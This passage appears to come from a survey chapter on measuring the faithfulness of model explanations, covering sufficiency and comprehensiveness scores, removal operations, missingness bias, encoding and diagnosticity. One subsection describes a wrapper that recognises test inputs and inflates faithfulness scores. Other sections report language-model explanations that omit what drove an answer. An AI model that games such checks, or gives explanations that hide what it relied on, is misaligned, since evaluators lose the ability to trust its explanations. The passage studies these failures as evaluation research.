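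An equal budget removes the most obvious unfairness, but phrase pairs still determine the lengths at which the other forms of explanation are compared. If a ranking of single words does best at one or two words, scores computed with a budget of ten won't show this.

Sun's 2026 thesis includes this framework, along with a more direct test of whether highlights reveal how a model uses supplied documents. Suppose two documents give conflicting answers, one naming Cleveland and the other Philadelphia. If the model answers "Cleveland", a useful explanation should highlight the first document, so the answer can be used to check the explanation. Across four datasets and five models, widely used techniques such as gradients were poor at identifying which document the model had used. Every technique's results also depended on document length and the position of the evidence. Sun therefore treats sufficiency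 and comprehensiveness as specific diagnostic tests, to be used alongside others.

### Scores for pruned language models

Tropeano and colleagues' 2026 study of pruning is a good example of current practice. Pruning removes parts of a language model so that it takes less computation to run. They took five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and removed up to 16 attention layers, which combine information from different words. At each stage they computed LIME and Kernel SHAP attributions for 200 inputs from each of eight datasets. They averaged the scores over the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens and over three random seeds, and tested each change for statistical significance. The experiments took more than 6,000 hours of processor time.

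The results for Mistral 7B on BoolQ, with LIME, are a warning about raw scores.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.836 | 0.145 | 0.344 |
| 8 | 0.830 | 0.157 | 0.316 |
| 12 | 0.772 | 0.140 | 0.195 |
| 16 | 0.501 | 0.053 | −0.003 |

With 16 layers removed, the model answers yes-or-no questions with about chance accuracy, yet it has the best sufficiency score in the table. A model that gives nearly the same probability whatever it reads will score close to 0 on both criteria, which is good for sufficiency and bad for comprehensiveness. Tropeano and colleagues note that falling confidence tends to lower both scores, but their main results are still raw scores, even though two of them had also worked on Edin and colleagues' normalization. Each pruned version is in effect a different model, so we can't tell from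 the raw scores how much worse the explanations became.

Falling confidence can't explain every change in the scores. Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B barely changed its accuracy on BoolQ (0.821 before, 0.820 after), but comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and sufficiency rose from 0.127 to 0.349. A general loss of confidence would have lowered both scores. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was back up to 0.342 and sufficiency back down to 0.125. This supports the study's conclusion that accuracy is a poor guide to whether explanations hold up after a model is changed.

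### What to report

Readers can interpret a pair of scores only if the evaluator states the following:

- **The formulas.** Give the direction of each score, whether it measures confidence or changes of class, and how negative values and normalization work.
- **The features.** State whether they are words, tokens or phrases, and whether the instructions in a prompt count. Tropeano and colleagues included the prompt, so their top 10% is 10% of the prompt and text together.
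- **The lengths.** List them, with the rounding rule, the divisor and any empty rationale in the average. For rationales without scores, give their average length.
- **The removal operation.** Deleting and masking words can give different scores for the same rationale.
- **The model.** Identify the trained version and give its accuracy, along with its average confidence on full and empty inputs.
- **The baseline.** Give the scores of random rationales at the same lengths, and the number of random draws.
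- **The sample.** Give the number of inputs, the number of seeds, the variation between inputs and the results for each predicted class.
- **Both scores at each length.** An average can conceal a change of winner like the one in the 100-word comment.

It also helps to publish the four probabilities for every input (full, empty, rationale only and rationale removed) so that readers can compute Carton and colleagues' normalized scores themselves. Average probabilities aren't enough, because the average of the normalized scores generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

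## Choosing what replaces the removed parts

Both scores compare the model's output on a real input with its output on an altered one, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a classifier was trained only on complete brain scans, and its confidence falls when someone blacks out part of a scan. The drop may come from the loss of evidence or just from the unfamiliar black squares.

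*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* describes a classifier that correctly found a tumor in a scan but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumor was still visible. One changed prediction doesn't prove much, since the model may have relied on the surrounding tissue. But when the classifier got masked scans wrong, it consistently called them "healthy", even when the researchers avoided masking the central area where tumors are most likely. This suggests that the black squares themselves affected the predictions.

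Such a bias can make an explanation look worse or better than it is. If masking pushes the model toward "healthy", a rationale for a tumor prediction gets a poor sufficiency score whatever it contains, and its comprehensiveness score is too high. For a healthy scan, almost any rationale looks sufficient and hardly any looks comprehensive.

### How much of the input is missing

The two tests remove different amounts of text. If a rationale marks 5 words of a 100-word comment, the sufficiency test removes 95 words and the comprehensiveness test removes 5. Across the four rationale lengths that Hase and colleagues used, the sufficiency tests removed an average of 79% of the text and the comprehensiveness tests removed 21%.

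The sufficiency test therefore usually produces inputs that look less like real ones than the comprehensiveness test does, and the difference is greatest for the shortest rationales. This matters for reduced explanations, which are meant to leave out as much as they can. The bias in masked brain scans also grew with the share of the image removed. When a rationale covers most of the input, the comprehensiveness test removes more than the sufficiency test.

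Deleting even a few words can change what a text seems to mean. Removing the first two words of "Nobody called you a moron" leaves "you a moron", which looks more like an attack than the original does.

### Five removal operations on one scan

Suppose a classifier gives a brain scan a 0.96 probability of a tumor. The scan consists of 16 square patches, and the rationale is the one patch that contains the tumor. The same rationale could get these scores, which are invented but realistic.

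| What replaces the removed patches | s(only R kept) | SUFF (lower is better) | s(R removed) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| A mask token | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Black (a baseline value) | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| A blurred copy | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Samples from a generative model | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

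**Deletion** is easy with text, but it moves the remaining words together, which can create new phrases. Deletion is impossible with most image models, which need a full grid of pixels. Vision transformers are an exception because they process an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model processes words, and can run with some patches removed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) recommends transformers for this reason.

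**A mask token** marks where a word was removed and keeps the other words in their original positions. BERT's original training included mask tokens, but only in place of a minority of the words, so a text that is 95% mask tokens is still unlike its training data.

**A baseline value** is a fixed substitute, such as black for a pixel, a vector of zeros for a word or the average for the income field in a loan application. No such value is neutral. In a head scan, the area outside the head is black, so a black patch may suggest that nothing is there. An income of zero is very different from an unknown income. Using the average income turns the score into a comparison with an average applicant, which is fine if that is the intended comparison.

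**Blurring** keeps the colors and rough shapes, so the image looks less damaged. But the tumor is still there as a bright smudge, and the model still gives a 0.55 probability of a tumor. The comprehensiveness score in the table is low because blurring doesn't fully remove the tumor.

**Sampling from a conditional distribution** means filling the gap many times with content that is plausible given what remains, then averaging the classifier's outputs. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Suppose the tissue around the missing patch is swollen, so 30 of 100 samples contain a new tumor. If the classifier gives those 30 samples 0.95 and the rest 0.02, the average is 0.30.

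That average is a reasonable estimate of what the remaining scan implies, but it changes the meaning of the score. A comprehensiveness score based on conditional sampling is low whenever the rest of the input makes the missing part predictable. If someone removes "moron" from an angry comment, a language model may well put another insult in its place. Sampling can also make a rationale look more sufficient than it is. A generator that sees only "moron" may write a hostile comment around it, and the classifier responds to the new text too.

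Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. They trained ten BERT models and ten RoBERTa models on each of SNLI and the film review excerpts of SST-2, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the words. For a given share, all five methods removed the same words, so they took differences in accuracy between methods as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the models.

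The two best methods were replacing words with mask tokens and using an attention mask, which makes the model ignore a word without moving the others. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with vectors of zeros than with mask tokens. For RoBERTa on the same dataset, deleting words was up to 4.72 points worse than using the attention mask. Sampling replacement words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method and over ten times slower than the others.

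The result for sampling is surprising, because perfect samples should allow the best possible guess from the remaining words. The samples in this experiment may often have been bad, because BERT and RoBERTa had to fill in up to 80% of a sentence. The finding is a reason to check the generator before relying on it, but it is weak evidence of what a current generator could do.

With recent language models, the choice of operation seems to affect the size of the scores more than their order. In control experiments, Pawar and colleagues either blanked out a factor or replaced it with a contrasting value. Under both operations, necessity declined similarly from the first factor a model had named to the later ones, but stronger changes gave higher scores overall. Two necessity scores, or two comprehensiveness scores, are therefore comparable only if the same operation produced them. An evaluator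 can repeat the evaluation with a second operation to see whether the ranking of the explanations changes.

### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

The usual argument against unfamiliar inputs comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They pointed out that if a model does worse on altered inputs, it's hard to tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar kind of input.

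Hase and colleagues don't think this is enough. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing some features clearly caused the output to change. Training on such inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that people who hear that a word was "important" expect this to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On an unfamiliar input, though, the output also depends on things the data never constrained, such as the model's random initial weights. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

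Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which never appears in the dictionary. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seed. Both models give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.30 and the other 0.80. The comprehensiveness score of "superb" is then 0.68 for the first model and 0.18 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

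Still, a developer whose model will meet incomplete inputs in use has good reason to care how it behaves on them, whatever the cause.

### Training on inputs with missing features

If the problem is that the model never learned from incomplete inputs, one remedy is to train it on them. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. They choose the words at random because computing real explanations during training would be far too slow.

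This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. On incomplete texts, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operations almost disappeared.

The scores changed too. The next table has the results of random search.

| Dataset | SUFF, ordinary training | SUFF, counterfactual training | COMP, ordinary training | COMP, counterfactual training |
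|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| BoolQ | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Evidence Inference | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| FEVER | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| MultiRC | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Sufficiency changed more than comprehensiveness only on SNLI, even though the sufficiency test removes more of the text. On the other four datasets, sufficiency hardly changed, while comprehensiveness fell by between 0.13 and 0.24. Hase and colleagues explain that both scores are easier to optimize on unfamiliar inputs, because a search can more easily find a subset that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

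The scores may also have fallen because counterfactual training changes what the models rely on. It often shows the model a comment in which "moron" is missing, "liar" remains and the label is still "attack". This encourages the model to use both insults, and a model with more backup evidence should have lower comprehensiveness scores for short rationales. So the fall probably reflects both this real change and the removal of an artifact, and the table doesn't separate the two.

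Hase and colleagues recommend counterfactual training even though it often makes the scores worse. They are right that a model isn't easier to explain just because its output changes sharply in response to mask tokens. But the method can't be used to explain a model that can't be retrained, and it doesn't guarantee that the explanations will stop depending on the random seed.

### Removing features and retraining

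Hooker and colleagues had proposed a different use of retraining, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An evaluator uses an attribution method to rank the features of every input in the dataset, removes the top-ranked ones, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the method found features that carried information about the label. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, such inputs are no longer unlike its training data.

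The objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose every abusive comment in a dataset contains both "moron" and "liar", and the original model uses only "moron". A faithful explanation marks "moron". ROAR deletes that word throughout the dataset and trains a new model, which learns to use "liar" instead, so accuracy stays the same. The explanation fails the test even though it was right about the original model.

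The new model can also learn to predict the label from the gaps left by the removed words. Carton and colleagues guarded against this problem in their second predictor.

ROAR is better suited to finding which features of a dataset are informative. It judges an attribution method over a whole dataset, so it can't be used to check whether one applicant or one commenter got an accurate explanation. Hase and colleagues make a similar objection to training a separate model for scoring, since it may not behave like the model in use. Counterfactual training avoids this problem because the deployed model is itself the one being explained.

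Researchers haven't abandoned retraining, because distribution shift remains a problem for tests that alter the input of an already trained model. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, describes it as a major concern.

### Soft scores

Another way to make the altered inputs less strange is to remove part of every word instead of all of some words. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, do this with a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If *xᵢ* is the embedding of word *i* and *aᵢ* is its attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered embedding is

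xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, with each entry of eᵢ drawn from Bernoulli(q).

Each number in the embedding keeps its value with probability *q* and otherwise becomes 0. Soft sufficiency uses *q* = *aᵢ*, so important words keep most of their values. Soft comprehensiveness uses *q* = 1 − *aᵢ*, so important words lose the most. The rest of the calculation follows the normalized scores of Carton and colleagues. Higher scores are better for both measures.

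Suppose an attribution method gives "moron" a score of 0.9, "liar" 0.8 and every other word 0.1. Each BERT embedding has 768 numbers. The soft sufficiency test keeps about 691 of them for "moron", 614 for "liar" and 77 for each other word. The soft comprehensiveness test keeps about 77 for "moron", 154 for "liar" and 691 for each other word.

The soft scores need no cutoff *k*, and they use the attribution values. Two methods that pick the same top two words in a different order get identical ordinary scores at that cutoff, but their soft scores can differ. However, the soft scores also depend on the scale of the attributions. Halving every value leaves the ranking unchanged but removes much more of the text in the soft sufficiency test.

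Zhao and Aletras used a measure called diagnosticity to check whether the soft scores are better. They paired each real attribution vector with a random one for the same text and counted how often the real one got the better score. The experiment covered five attribution methods and four datasets.

| Score | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
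| Normalized sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better on average, but these numbers are low, since a coin toss would give 0.5. Ties count as failures, which may explain part of the shortfall, and some of the real attributions may have been no better than random. Even so, rating the real explanation as better in 53% of cases is weak evidence that a score detects faithfulness. Results also varied by task, with soft comprehensiveness reaching 0.649 on news articles but only 0.406 on MultiRC, where the ordinary version got 0.434.

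It's also unclear how closely the softened inputs resemble what the model was trained on. Many language models train with dropout, which sets a small share of their internal numbers to 0 at random, and the soft scores use the same operation. But a word with 90% of its embedding set to 0 is far outside what dropout normally produces.

Some researchers now report both ordinary and soft scores. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) used both to test whether explanations are equally good for texts about men and women, because earlier work had found that removing whole words can make the measurements inaccurate. Reporting both is a sensible precaution as long as nobody treats the soft scores as the correct ones.

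### Correcting the model's outputs

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the distortion caused by how features are removed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that blacking out pixels pushed image classifiers toward unrelated classes and made it harder for them to use the rest of the image. LIME's explanations also became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

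One can measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on altered inputs. If *p_c* is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in class *c*, and *q_c* is the share of altered inputs, then

bias = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

summed over the classes. It is 0 if the shares are the same. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

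*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* introduces a cheap correction called MCal. It leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. If *z* is the list of logits, the corrected list is

Wz + b,

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a list of constants. For a brain scan classifier with four classes, that makes only 20 numbers to fit. The researchers fit them on pairs of complete and altered inputs, so that the corrected output for an altered input matches the class the model predicted for the complete one. The fitting problem has no false optima, and each of their test runs took at most five seconds. Because the bias grows with the share removed, they fit a separate correction for each share, such as 1/16 or 2/16 of an image.

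They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and patient records. On one of the three image datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling the gaps with the average color reduced it only to 0.097. On one of the three datasets of patient records, the bias fell from 0.102 to 0.00002. Retraining did better on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. MCal's advantage elsewhere depends on many separate corrections, since a single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining.

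A bias near 0 can hide errors, because the measure compares only the overall share of each class and misses errors that cancel out. Any change in the shares also counts as bias, even when the change is justified. Masking 15 of the 16 patches in a scan, for example, will often remove the tumor, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer.

MCal learns to restore the original prediction on altered inputs, which tends to improve sufficiency and reduce comprehensiveness. On the brain scans, the explanations of corrected models did have better sufficiency scores. The researchers also computed the comprehensiveness formula under the name "sensitivity" and found that it fell. They counted this as an improvement because it showed that the model was more robust, but for someone judging whether an explanation is complete, a lower score is worse.

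MCal needs the model's logits, which companies that sell access to language models don't always provide. And like counterfactual training, it changes the model, so the explanations describe the corrected version. Classification accuracy didn't fall, so a developer could deploy that version.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) showed in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanation methods use. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both differences between probabilities, so they can be wrong even when the predicted class is right.

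### Sufficiency of free-text explanations

Language models often explain their answers in sentences, which don't specify which input words to keep or remove. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency to such explanations. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sufficiency is Relative*, which summarizes its main theorem well.

One can test a rationale on other inputs that contain the same features, as Anchors does. Nguyen and colleagues instead use inputs that could have the same explanation. Their version works for any kind of explanation, but it requires deciding which inputs to consider and how likely each one is.

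A theorem shows that the choice of replacement can determine whether an explanation counts as sufficient. If the model's output varies across the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

Suppose a model's prediction is explained by "the comment contains the word 'moron'". The model gives a 0.97 probability of an attack when the word is an insult, and 0.07 when someone quotes it, as in a request to stop calling people morons. If 99% of the comments with this word are insults, the model's average output on them is 0.96, and the explanation is almost perfectly sufficient for an insult. If half of them are quotations, the same model's average output is 0.52, and the same explanation is clearly insufficient.

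The theorem also applies to ordinary rationales, because a removal operation is a choice of distribution over altered inputs. Filling every gap with black puts all the probability on a single altered image, while sampling spreads it over many. The exception is an explanation for which the output never varies, and a neural network verifier proves this within the range of values it checks. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) has a parallel result for explanations that are simplified models. Even if such a model does about as well as the original on the training data, a modest shift toward rare cases that it gets wrong will make it perform worse than the original.

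For free text, Nguyen and colleagues let the language model supply the distribution. Nguyen and colleagues lay out the procedure for their metric, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), as follows:

1. Give the model the input and record its distribution of outputs.
2. Ask it to explain its answer.
3. Give it the explanation and ask it to write alternative inputs that fit.
4. Run it on those inputs and compare the outputs with the original ones.

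Suppose a model flags a comment and explains that it did so because the writer called another editor a moron. We then ask the model to write ten other comments that fit this explanation. If it flags all ten, the explanation is self-consistently sufficient. If it flags only four, the explanation left out something else in the original comment that must have contributed.

Older tests plant a known influence in the input, such as a hint that the answer is A, and check whether the explanation mentions it, so they can detect only influences that someone thought to plant. SCSuff doesn't need a planted influence, and its results agreed with those of the older tests where both could be run.

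Nguyen and colleagues' main finding is that language models' explanations are generally insufficient, even in what they call a favorable setting, where the model is judged on inputs it wrote to match its own explanation. The scores correlated only weakly with the model's size, its accuracy or the entropy of its outputs, so there is little reason to expect that larger or more accurate models will fix the problem by themselves. The model's internal state at the final token predicted the highest and lowest scores, so developers might be able to detect bad explanations without generating alternative inputs.

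A good SCSuff score shows only that an explanation is sufficient for the inputs the model generates, which may differ from real comments. A model that writes near copies of the original comment would get a good score too easily, and one that writes comments that don't fit the explanation could get a bad score even if the explanation was fine. SCSuff also favors explanations that repeat the verdict. Given "This comment is a personal attack", the model would write other personal attacks and flag them, but the commenter still wouldn't know which words were the problem.

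## Checking whether a good score can be trusted

A developer who controls the model can raise both scores without changing the explanations. Both tests run the model on altered inputs, which usually look nothing like real ones, so a model can recognize them and respond differently.

### A wrapper that recognizes the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a program that does this. It wraps an existing text classifier and adds a case detector, a second model that predicts whether a text is whole, a rationale alone, or the remainder after a rationale is removed. For altered texts, the detector also predicts which class the classifier gave the original. If the text looks whole, the wrapper returns the classifier's answer. If it looks like a rationale from a text classified as "positive", the wrapper reports a confidence of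 1 in that class. If it looks like the remainder of such a text, the wrapper reports a confidence of 0 in that class.

Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great.", with "like" and "acting is great" as the rationale.

| | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "positive", whole review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence, rationale only | 0.8 | 1.0 |
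| Confidence, rationale removed | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| COMP (higher is better) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| SUFF (lower is better) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A user sees the same prediction and the same marked words in both cases, but comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7. That is the highest possible score here, because confidence started at 0.7 and can't fall below 0.

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five ERASER datasets, using the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. These are some of the results, with sufficiency scores converted so that lower is better.

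| Dataset and attribution method | COMP before | COMP after | SUFF before | SUFF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Movie Reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| MultiRC, LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| MultiRC, random words | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

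The detector recognized 99% of whole texts on average, so the predictions hardly changed. Comprehensiveness had more room to improve than sufficiency, which was already close to its limit on Movie Reviews.

The most worrying result is in the last row, for MultiRC. Random words scored 0.75 on comprehensiveness as explanations of the wrapped model, while LIME's explanations of the unwrapped model scored 0.31. If two companies published these scores, a buyer comparing them would choose the one whose explanations were random words.

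The classifiers and detectors were BERT models, but the trick would also work with newer models, because a text with 90% of its words missing is easy to recognize. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the detector might fail if the altered texts looked like real ones, which is one more reason to repeat a test with a different removal operation.

### Giving the test to a separate evaluator

If the original model's predictions on rationales can't be trusted, another model could make them instead. EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a separate evaluator on texts with random words masked, along with their correct labels. The evaluator predicts the label from each rationale alone. If its accuracy is far below the original model's, the rationales probably contain little real evidence. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10% as a warning.

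Two methods can avoid the warning on Movie Reviews, where the original model was 92.5% accurate. One marks the words in the review that, in the training data, are most typical of the class the model predicted. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one word marked per review, 83.7% with ten (just inside the cutoff), and 92.4% with a hundred.

The other method uses the evaluator to find a single word that would make it predict the desired class, and marks that word. The evaluator's accuracy then matches the original model's exactly. Someone without access to the evaluator can train substitutes on the same data and combine their votes, which avoided the warning at about 50 words or more.

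The first method does mark real evidence about the label, such as words typical of positive reviews. But it never checks which words the model used, and it would mark the same words for any two models that made the same prediction. A good EVAL-X score can therefore show that a rationale contains evidence about the label, but not that the rationale is faithful to a particular model.

### When the choice of features gives away the label

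Suppose a system distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. It reads the patient's whole record, then marks height if pneumonia is likely and hair color if it isn't. Neither feature is evidence about pneumonia, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell the diagnosis from which one is marked. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses this example to introduce encoding, in which the choice of features gives information about the label beyond what their values provide.

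To define it, let *v* be a set of features with values *a*, let *y* be the label, and let *E_v* be 1 if the method marks exactly that set and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, for some of the explanations it gives,

*y* and *E_v* are dependent, given that x_v = a.

Even when the reader already knows the values of the marked features, learning that the method chose them changes the probability of the label. For example, knowing that a patient is 170 cm tall is almost no help in predicting pneumonia, but knowing that the method marked height is nearly enough to predict it.

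The marked features can also be real evidence. Troponin is a protein whose level in the blood can reveal heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death if the level is abnormal, while a chest X-ray is more informative if it is normal. Suppose an explanation always marks the relevant image but never the troponin level.

The simplest mathematical model in the paper has this structure. In the patient example, each of the three results is abnormal half the time, independently of the others. If troponin is abnormal, the outcome agrees with the heart scan 90% of the time, and otherwise it agrees with the X-ray 90% of the time. An abnormal heart scan by itself therefore implies a 0.7 probability of death, the average of 0.9 when troponin is abnormal and 0.5 when it is normal. If we also know that the method marked the scan, the probability rises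 to 0.9, because the method marks the scan only when troponin is abnormal.

### Measuring encoding

Puli and colleagues measure this extra information with a quantity they call ENCODE-METER:

ENCODE-METER = average of I(E_v; y | x_v = a),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. It is 0 exactly when the method doesn't encode. They subtract it from the EVAL-X score, here the average logarithm of the probability that the marked values give to the label, to get a score called STRIPE-X:

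STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER.

They set α to 20 in their experiments. The formulas give these results for the chest pain example.

| What the explanation marks | EVAL-X (higher is better) | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant image | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Troponin, always | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Troponin and the relevant image | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

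EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if only one feature is allowed, EVAL-X ranks the explanation that hides the troponin highest. STRIPE-X ranks that explanation last. With a large enough α, STRIPE-X scores any explanation that encodes below any that doesn't.

STRIPE-X also gives a threshold. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below the negative entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for two equally likely outcomes. A lower score is therefore a sign of encoding, as long as the estimates are accurate. This condition matters because an evaluator has to train models to estimate both terms, and α multiplies any error in the second.

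In one image experiment, each input had four patches, two with colors and two with photographs of a cat or dog. One of the colors determined which photograph supplied the label. An explanation that marked only the relevant photograph hid the role of the color, yet its EVAL-X score was −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always marking the same photograph. Its STRIPE-X score was −0.87, below the threshold. Under ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model, it scored the same as the complete explanation.

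The researchers then ran REAL-X, an existing method that learns to select features, and limited it to one patch. It marked only the relevant photograph for every image in the dataset. The limit on length was enough to make it hide the color without any instruction to do so.

They also found encoding in explanations from Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They gave it reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In some reviews, the second sentence was instead an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked for the sentiment about the movie and all the words used to choose it. The model marked only "hollow" for the review above, and only "resplendent" when the second sentence reversed the adjectives. On more than 70% of the reviews, it marked the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was right. The STRIPE-X score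 was −2.78.

These reviews follow an artificial template, and the score covers only the five most common selections. But an omission like this would mislead a reader into thinking the second sentence was irrelevant.

### Why trained predictors are especially exposed

An ordinary sufficiency test gives the rationale to a model trained on whole inputs. Such a model would not have learned to associate a marked height with pneumonia, so given only the height, it should return something close to its default prediction, and the sufficiency score will be poor.

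A predictor trained on rationales learns any pattern that reduces its errors, including a code. In the pneumonia example, it could diagnose patients as accurately as a model that had read the whole record, so the rationale would seem perfectly sufficient. The selector-and-predictor design carries this risk, which *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* traces to the selection step. Puli and colleagues cite a case in which learned explanation methods marked a single black background pixel in images of handwritten digits, and that pixel predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

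Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that the problem persists in a newer family of models. These models take a graph, such as a molecule represented as linked atoms, select part of it as the explanation, and predict from that part. In one artificial task, the label depends on whether a graph has more red or blue nodes, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. A model can select the green node as its explanation when there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise, and still classify every graph correctly. The researchers prove that several published designs can reach the lowest possible error with explanations like this.

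They then deliberately trained three model designs to give such explanations. One dataset consisted of film reviews in graph form, each with an added comma and period, and the models learned to signal the sentiment by marking one or the other. Their accuracy was between 82.3% and 82.8%, compared with 83.1% to 84.3% after ordinary training. The paper also reports that such explanations can emerge without manipulation.

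Existing tests often missed the bad explanations. On the film reviews, a sufficiency test that removed everything outside the explanation rejected 8%, 51% and 50% of the bad explanations from the three designs. A comprehensiveness test, which removed the explanation instead, rejected 44%, 19% and 9%. A new sufficiency test called EST, which allows many kinds of changes to the rest of the graph, did better but still rejected only 49% to 62%.

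The colored nodes show how a meaningless explanation can pass. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes. With both counts at zero, there are still at least as many red nodes as blue, so the model marks green again and repeats its prediction. The green node therefore looks sufficient, although the model never used its color to decide anything.

### Comparing real explanations with random ones

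A faithfulness metric should at least rate a real explanation as more faithful than a random one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested six metrics this way. They used three text datasets and two classifiers, and assembled 8,000 pairs of attribution vectors for each combination of dataset and classifier. One vector in each pair came from an attribution method such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and the other gave every word a random number. Their measure, diagnosticity, is how often a metric rates the real vector as more faithful. Zhao and Aletras later used the same measure for the soft scores.

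| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

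Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because these metrics were the most reliable on average and needed few model runs. The metric based on whether the predicted class changes did badly, mainly because removing one word rarely changes the class, so most pairs of explanations tied.

Even the best metric gave the random vector an equal or better score in about a quarter of the pairs. So beating a random explanation on a single text is weak evidence. The average over hundreds of texts should easily distinguish a real method from a random one, but distinguishing two serious methods is harder because their scores will be much closer.

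The test also assumes that the real explanations are more faithful than the random ones, which nobody can check directly. Chan and colleagues prove that if each real explanation has a probability above 1 − ε of being more faithful than the random one, the measured rate differs from the true rate by less than ε. They argue that ε is small because attribution methods are at least based on the model. If ε were 0.1, the error could be almost 10 percentage points, more than the gap between the top three metrics.

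Zhao and Aletras found much lower rates for the normalized scores, so evaluators should run the random comparison on their own model and data instead of relying on a published rate.

### Models with nothing to explain

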